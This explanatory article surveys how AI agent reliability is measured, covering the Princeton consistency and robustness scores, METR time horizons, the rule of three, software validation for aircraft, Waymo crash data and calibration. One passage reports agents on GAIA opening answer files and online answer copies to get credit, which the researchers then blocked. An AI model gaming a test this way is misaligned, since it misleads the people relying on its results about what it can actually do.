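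Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. Researchers have to run the agents to find out, as Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the models that scored highest on Google's exam.

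They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve scores.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same result, took similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How well accuracy held up when tools failed, data formats changed or the instructions had different wording |
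| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results |
| Safety | How often an agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were |

The agents worked on tasks from two existing benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, can involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In tau-bench, the agents dealt with airline customers and could change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

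The agents did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding. They acknowledge that agents may be less consistent in practice, since people may use a higher temperature because it sometimes improves accuracy.

To test robustness, the researchers introduced changes that an agent could encounter at work. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. In other runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or renamed fields and changed the format of dates and data.

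### A mistake in the consistency score

The study's first version, a preprint, had a mistake in its main measure of consistency, which Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado each reported independently. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the problem and gives corrected scores, which are the ones to use.

The score should be 1 when every run of a task has the same result and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The old formula divided the variance of the results (how spread out they are) by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the answer from 1. But it calculated the variance of the results using a method for estimating the variance of a larger population from a sample, which made it 25% too large for five runs.

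Take a task with four successes in five runs. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the formula used 0.20. The score came out as

1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25

and the software replaced the negative number with zero. Any other mixture of successes and failures also gave zero. The preprint had therefore measured only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

The corrected formula is

consistency = (2p − 1)^2

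where p is the share of runs that succeed. For four successes in five runs, it gives (1.6 − 1)^2 = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the same set of runs, the correction can only raise the score, so the preprint understated how consistent the agents were. Even the corrected averages range from only 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 implies that the five runs disagreed on 14% to 20% of tasks, depending on whether the splits were mostly three to two or four to one. A score of 0.55 implies disagreement on 47% to 70% of tasks.

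An agent that fails every time also scores 1 for consistency. The measure is designed to separate consistency from success, but this makes the score easy to misread. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker completed only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, completed 50.3%.

This pattern has a mathematical explanation. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its average consistency must be at least (2a − 1)^2. That minimum is 0.44 for an agent with 16.7% accuracy, zero at 50% accuracy, and 0.81 at 95%.

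Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. The formula also counts a model as consistent when it fails the same tasks every time, which could also explain some small models' scores. pass^k avoids this ambiguity because it gives no credit for failure, but it combines accuracy and consistency in one number, and a buyer would want to see them separately.

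The agents' methods varied between runs, as did their results. One score compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs, and another compares the order of the actions. For example, an agent might search, open a file, read it and answer in one run, then open the file before searching in the next. It would score 1 for its choice of actions and 0.5 for their order. Across the 15 agents, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the choice of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

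Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's work is harder to audit when its methods vary. Judging by the resource scores, the time, money and number of calls used for the same task also varied, typically differing from their average by roughly 21% to 39%, which makes it harder to set a budget.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming program that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out or reweighting any score that doesn't suit the application.

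### Broken tools and reworded instructions

The robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.90.

The agents coped well with tool faults, with an average score of 0.97 on the tracker, compared with 0.95 for changes in format and 0.86 for rewording. At 0.86, an agent that normally completes 70% of tasks would complete about 60% when they were phrased differently. All 15 agents scored lower for rewording than for tool faults, and their rewording scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

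Rabanser and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a change of phrasing. A plausible explanation is that a failed tool returns an error message, so the agent can try again. When an agent misunderstands an instruction, it gets no such message and carries on.

The comparison also depends on how severe the changes were. If tools had failed half the time instead of a fifth, the agents might have done worse on faults than on rewording. Some paraphrases may also have changed the task. The study still shows that ordinary variation in wording can substantially reduce accuracy, even in agents that handle technical faults well.

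Because the ratio compares totals, it misses new failures that are offset by new successes, although the affected customers would notice them. It also doesn't measure how good the agent was to begin with. The agent with 16.7% accuracy, for example, has a perfect score for tool faults.

Newer models had better safety results, breaking fewer rules in tau-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious failures. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and still had a safety score of 0.97, because the score weights the rate of violations by their average severity. The violations were judged by an AI model, which can also make mistakes.

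### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The best-known claim in Rabanser and colleagues' study is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scales. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and even poor agents do fairly well on it, so it has less room to rise. From the least to the most accurate agent on the tracker, accuracy rises 63 points, from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85, or 16 points on the same scale. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, those gains are 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability, so reliability still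 lags, but by much less than it does in points.

Accuracy and reliability are also more closely related than the claim might suggest. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate. A single overall score doesn't show that most of the difference in reliability between the least and the most accurate agent comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97.

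An agent's rank depends heavily on how the scores are weighted. If a company considered only whether repeated runs give the same result and whether rewording matters, and weighted the two scores equally, the agent with 16.7% accuracy would move from last place to sixth. Few companies would want that agent, but they couldn't tell from those two scores that its accuracy was so low.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, recommended accepting the study but criticized its equal weights, because in finance a serious violation costs far more than an unpredictable bill. The study offers little guidance on adjusting the weights. The reviewer also asked whether some of the twelve scores measure nearly the same thing, which would count it twice. Another criticism was that agents rated their own confidence after finishing a task, and the wording of the request can influence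 such ratings.

Other researchers would choose different dimensions. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues add whether the system can recover from failures and whether people can govern it. An agent that deletes a database and restores it a minute later would score better on their dimensions than on Princeton's.

The two sets of tasks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Neither covers medicine or law, and tau-bench has only 26 tasks, so a four-to-one split in outcomes on a single task lowers an agent's average consistency there by about 0.025. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set. A different scaffold might have retried failed steps or checked the agent's work more often.

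A more serious flaw in the original GAIA tests was that agents could find the answers. The agent could open a file containing the correct answer to its task. Other folders had names that revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. Princeton University reports many cases of agents going straight to one of those copies. An agent that looks up the answer gets credit for a task it may not be able to do.

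The researchers blocked all three routes before publishing the final results. They also fixed a fault that had made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet. The consistency formula would have scored those repeated failures as perfectly consistent. The overall trend held after these repairs and under the new formula, which makes it somewhat more credible.

Earlier research had also found that more capable models were not always more reliable. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that larger models trained more to follow instructions still made errors on questions that people find easy, and were more likely than earlier models to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question.

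Zhou and colleagues' test, ReliabilityBench, compares models' results with people's own judgments of difficulty. The 2026 paper *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* describes its questions about arithmetic, scrambled words, geography, science and rearranging information, which 189 people in the United States and Britain also answered. The models Zhou's team tested are long out of date, but Google's exam showed the same kind of failure in much newer ones.

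There is also evidence that reliability does not always lag behind capability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on working out why computer systems had failed. Each model tried every case three times, with several kinds of agent software. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. But the share solved on only some tries fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the share solved all three times must have risen by more than 25 points.

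In that experiment, the better model's main advantage was reliability, the opposite of what Princeton found on GAIA. The experiment covered one pair of models and one kind of work, so it doesn't refute the Princeton study, but it makes a general law unlikely. Someone who wants to know whether a new model is more reliable at a particular job has to test it on that job more than once. With Luna, the same agent solved 62% of the cases on one pass and 76% on another.

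## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

A run of tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of tests. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The lowest failure rates that engineers ask for would take thousands of years to demonstrate this way. Long tasks make this harder because they require a very low error rate at each step.

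### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, its chance of completing n independent steps is p^n, as with pass^k. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it has to get about 99.99% of steps right, so it has to make errors 100 times less often.

Agents can do better than this if they correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of success becomes

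(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

The table shows the effect on an agent that gets 99% of steps right at first.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that repairs 99% of its errors leaves as many unrepaired as an agent that makes 100 times fewer errors and repairs none. But it can repair only the errors it detects and can undo. An agent that runs its own code will detect a crash but may miss a wrong total, and an agent that deletes a database can restore it only from a backup.

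### How long a task can an agent finish?

The steps in a real task are hard to count, because two agents may divide it up differently. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

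The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
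| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so these figures may have changed somewhat. The trend is clearer than any single estimate. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

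The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The January set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify the first group in advance could rely on it for those tasks. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the agents it tested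 did worse on messier tasks.

### From 50% to 99%

Few people would delegate important work to an agent that fails half the time. For such work, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and it is much shorter. METR originally estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate the horizon at any success rate. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon T is its half-life:

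chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

If a task is twice as long, the chance of success is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at a success rate q is

T × ln q / ln 0.5

which is 0.32 × T for 80% and 0.0145 × T for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes.

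METR's curve has a different shape, with a second number that controls how steeply success declines. Ord found that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that contradicted the constant rate. Hamilton used a more flexible formula in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. One possible reason is that agents tend to fail early on tasks they cannot do, so the attempts that get further are mostly on tasks that suit them.

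The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The second row uses the ratio between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, and the third sets the number that controls the decline to 0.6, a typical value from Hamilton's analysis.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| METR's type of curve | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes |
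| Declining failure rate | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% and 17 at 99%. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the declining-rate curve does. METR's type fits slightly better overall, but the data are not enough to tell which is right for very short tasks. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

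METR doesn't report them. To do so, it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long people take to do them. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If three of the 228 tasks were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent would complete only 98.7% of the set.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. This is reasonable but uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which puzzled Ord, though the data for any one model are noisy. Even if the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the others, nobody knows how long it is now. Under the constant-rate model, it is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of three and a half years at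 METR's original pace or a little over two years at the pace since 2023. If the declining-rate curve is right, the delay is longer.

People's success also declines with the length of a task, but more slowly. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. If their failure rate were constant, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but notes that pooling people of different ability would also produce a slow decline.

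### The rule of three

To measure high reliability directly, testers can run a system many times and count the failures. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

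p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A system has to fail much less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at the target rate of once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 47,000 tests in total, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim.

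Someone also has to judge whether each answer is right. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each suggested dose, checking 30,000 doses will take 2,500 hours. If the checkers miss half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 examined whether testing could ever show that software is reliable enough to control aircraft. A common target was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

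*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

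Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to record how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military control program, 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

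The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure in 93 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

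In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate will make mistakes in the same places. Six AI models that all undercount objects in crowded pictures also fail together.

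Testing can also make versions of a program seem to fail independently when they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli note that engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

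Systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly are an exception. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. This is encouraging for AI programs that review documents, for example, because testers can quickly run them on years of past cases. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

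### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of testing in another way. If someone has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program runs for a thousand hours of testing without a failure, that justifies only 50% confidence that it will run for another thousand without one. To be much more confident, an engineer needs good reasons to trust the program before testing it.

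A developer's record is one such reason. It is useful evidence, but much too weak to support a one-in-a-billion claim. If a company has completed ten similar projects and all of them met their reliability targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11-in-12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its target. This estimate also assumes that the new project is similar to the others, which is hard to measure for software.

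A mathematical proof can establish that a design has a particular property, but it gives no protection if its formal description of the program and its surroundings is wrong. Engineers can also build a new product by making small changes to one with a long record of safe use, or by putting the safety functions in a separate part simple enough to analyze. Littlewood and Strigini recommend both, but argue that all these kinds of evidence together will not support the most extreme claims of reliability. They also suggest designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on the software being that reliable.

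In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also argued that the limit to what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that this limit is fixed.

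### Assumptions that AI systems break

The rule of three assumes that the tests match real use, that they are independent of each other, and that the system does not change after testing. AI systems often violate all three assumptions, and ordinary software can violate them too.

A test on the wrong mix of cases gives the wrong bound. Suppose a hospital tests a dosing program on 30,000 orders, 1,500 of them for children, and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 for all orders but 1 in 500 for children's orders, because 3/1,500 is 0.2%. A children's hospital should use the second figure. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have a harder problem, because they can't list in advance everything people will ask.

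Related tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If testers write 300 questions and have software reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 tests. But if the model gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, those tests provide no more information than 300 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. Real models are usually somewhere in between, since some of their errors depend on the wording.

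Changing a system weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and they saw no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time again. Retraining a language model may change any of its answers, whereas a programmer who fixes one function in ordinary software can at least examine what else uses it.

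### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

The best-documented attempt to show that an AI system rarely fails involves self-driving cars. Deaths are rare even with human drivers, at roughly one per 100 million miles in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

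The report's simplest example, which Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted to a mailing list of safety engineers, is an application of the rule of three. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

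Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with the safer cars, and chance alone can easily shift such a count by six or seven. A larger improvement is much easier to detect.

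Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Companies put the cars on the road anyway, relying on simulations, test tracks and supervised driving. Most of the direct evidence of the cars' safety has come from carrying passengers.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

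| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the count could be low partly by chance. But Waymo's underlying rate is unlikely to be more than nine serious crashes over this distance, which would still be a reduction of 84%.

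The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and the human figures come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human figure for injuries because national research estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injuries would still be about three-quarters. Peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describe the method, though Waymo's own researchers helped write them.

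An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They discarded about a quarter, including incidents off public roads, and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

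The researchers' judgments about what people would report are debatable. But many drivers don't report crashes that they should, so the human figure is probably too low and the comparison may be unfair to Waymo.

The benefit varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

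IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody outside those companies can calculate a crash rate.

### Is the comparison fair?

Several researchers doubt that these results show robotaxis are safer in general. Zipper (2026) interviewed some of them for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

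Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are less serious, which favors Waymo. But highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look better. The results are good evidence about city driving but weak evidence about other kinds of driving. They also don't cover driving in snow, because Waymo's five cities in this data get very little of it.

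Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. A stronger reply is that the cars' airbags deploy even when no one is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82%, the same as injuries.

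The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's comparison shows what happens when its cars replace typical driving, but not whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Testing that would require the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, and there is no good record of how many miles they drive.

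Averages can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Gizmodo describes a study in which automated cars had fewer accidents than human drivers overall but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. The study was not limited to Waymo, so it is a reason to check Waymo's record at those times but not evidence that the record is bad.

Waymo's cars can also fail together because, unlike human drivers, they all run the same software. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of them stopped at once and blocked major intersections. A crash rate calculated from ordinary days would not have predicted this, because the cars' behavior had a common cause. Missy Cummings of George Mason University has argued that the company's remote staff, who help cars in confusing situations, may have played a role in the stoppages. The crash record therefore measures the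 combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

### Deaths and software updates

Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes but doesn't yet compare them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough. In its first 127 million miles, its cars were involved in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles.

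The arithmetic is correct, but two crashes are far too few to support a conclusion. The average rate would predict 1.6 deaths over that distance. A count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% of the average to more than four times it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 144 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, so at that pace it would need another nine years, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

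Until then, the case that Waymo prevents deaths is indirect. It has far fewer serious crashes, and its cars don't speed or drive drunk. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Littlewood and Strigini thought this kind of evidence could add to road testing, but its value depends on how accurate the simulator is. Crashes that people have caused are also much easier to simulate than new kinds that software might cause.

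Software updates are a more lasting problem. Waymo combines results from every version of its software, but Koopman thinks companies should restart the mileage count after each major update, because a bad one could suddenly make the cars dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have been the cause, and Waymo did not directly address this. In response to the broader criticism, Waymo says that it tests every major update before release and that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each.

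If Waymo restarted its mileage count with every software update, it could still check whether each version causes fewer injuries than human drivers, but no version would drive far enough to compare deaths. Suppose each version stays on the road for three months and drives 48 million miles, which is Waymo's recent pace. Human drivers would have about 180 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 32 at their average rate, so a version that was no safer than people would stand out well before the three months ended. But human drivers would cause fewer than one death over the same distance.

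## Can errors be caught before they do harm?

Checks can stop many errors in time, but they tend to miss the ones that look most like right answers. A model's stated confidence is useful only if it drops when the model is wrong. A second model may make the same mistake as the first, and a person may accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. Machine-checked proof is much stronger, but it works only for claims that someone can state exactly.

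### How sure is the model?

Developers can get a confidence score from the probabilities a model calculates, or ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents this question after every task.

*Calibration*, as with autocorrect, is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, testers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The *calibration error* is the average gap across groups, with larger groups given more weight.

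*Discrimination* means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities:

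Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

The table compares three invented models that each get 80 out of 100 answers right.

| | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 60% for the 80 right answers, 50% for the 20 wrong ones | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
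| Model C | 95% for 80 answers (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help anyone find its errors because they are the same for every answer. Model B's scores are badly wrong, yet anyone who noticed that its 50% answers were all wrong could pick out all 20 errors. Its developer could also fix the calibration by relabeling 60% as 100% and 50% as zero, while no relabeling would help find Model A's errors. Model A still has a slightly better Brier score than Model B, so a buyer who wants to find errors should check AUROC separately.

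Recent agents have a problem similar to Model A's. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench's customer service tasks but had mostly worsened on GAIA, the test for general assistants. In the updated results from Princeton University, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across 15 agents. The most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of tasks, has an AUROC of 0.54, while the least accurate, which completed 16.7%, has 0.57.

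A model's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.40 when it gets half its answers right and 0.10 when it gets 80% right. Some of the progress on calibration may therefore just reflect higher accuracy.

A similar problem affects Princeton's overall score for predictability, which is one minus the Brier score. An agent that completed 80% of tasks and always gave 80% confidence would score 0.84. The most accurate agent scored only 0.81. By the same calculation, three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always giving their average accuracy as their confidence. The comparison is a little unfair because an agent doesn't know its average accuracy in advance, although a developer who has tested it does.

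Mistakes in a test's answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because correct solutions it was confident in are marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the tau-bench tasks with faulty answer keys, calibration was among the scores that improved most.

### Handing over the doubtful answers

A system with good discrimination can *abstain*, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Of the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, 60 are wrong. The next 100 include 20 errors, the next 300 include 15, and the 500 most confident answers include five.

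| Answers sent to a person | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 of 900 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 20 of 800 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 5 of 500 | 1% |

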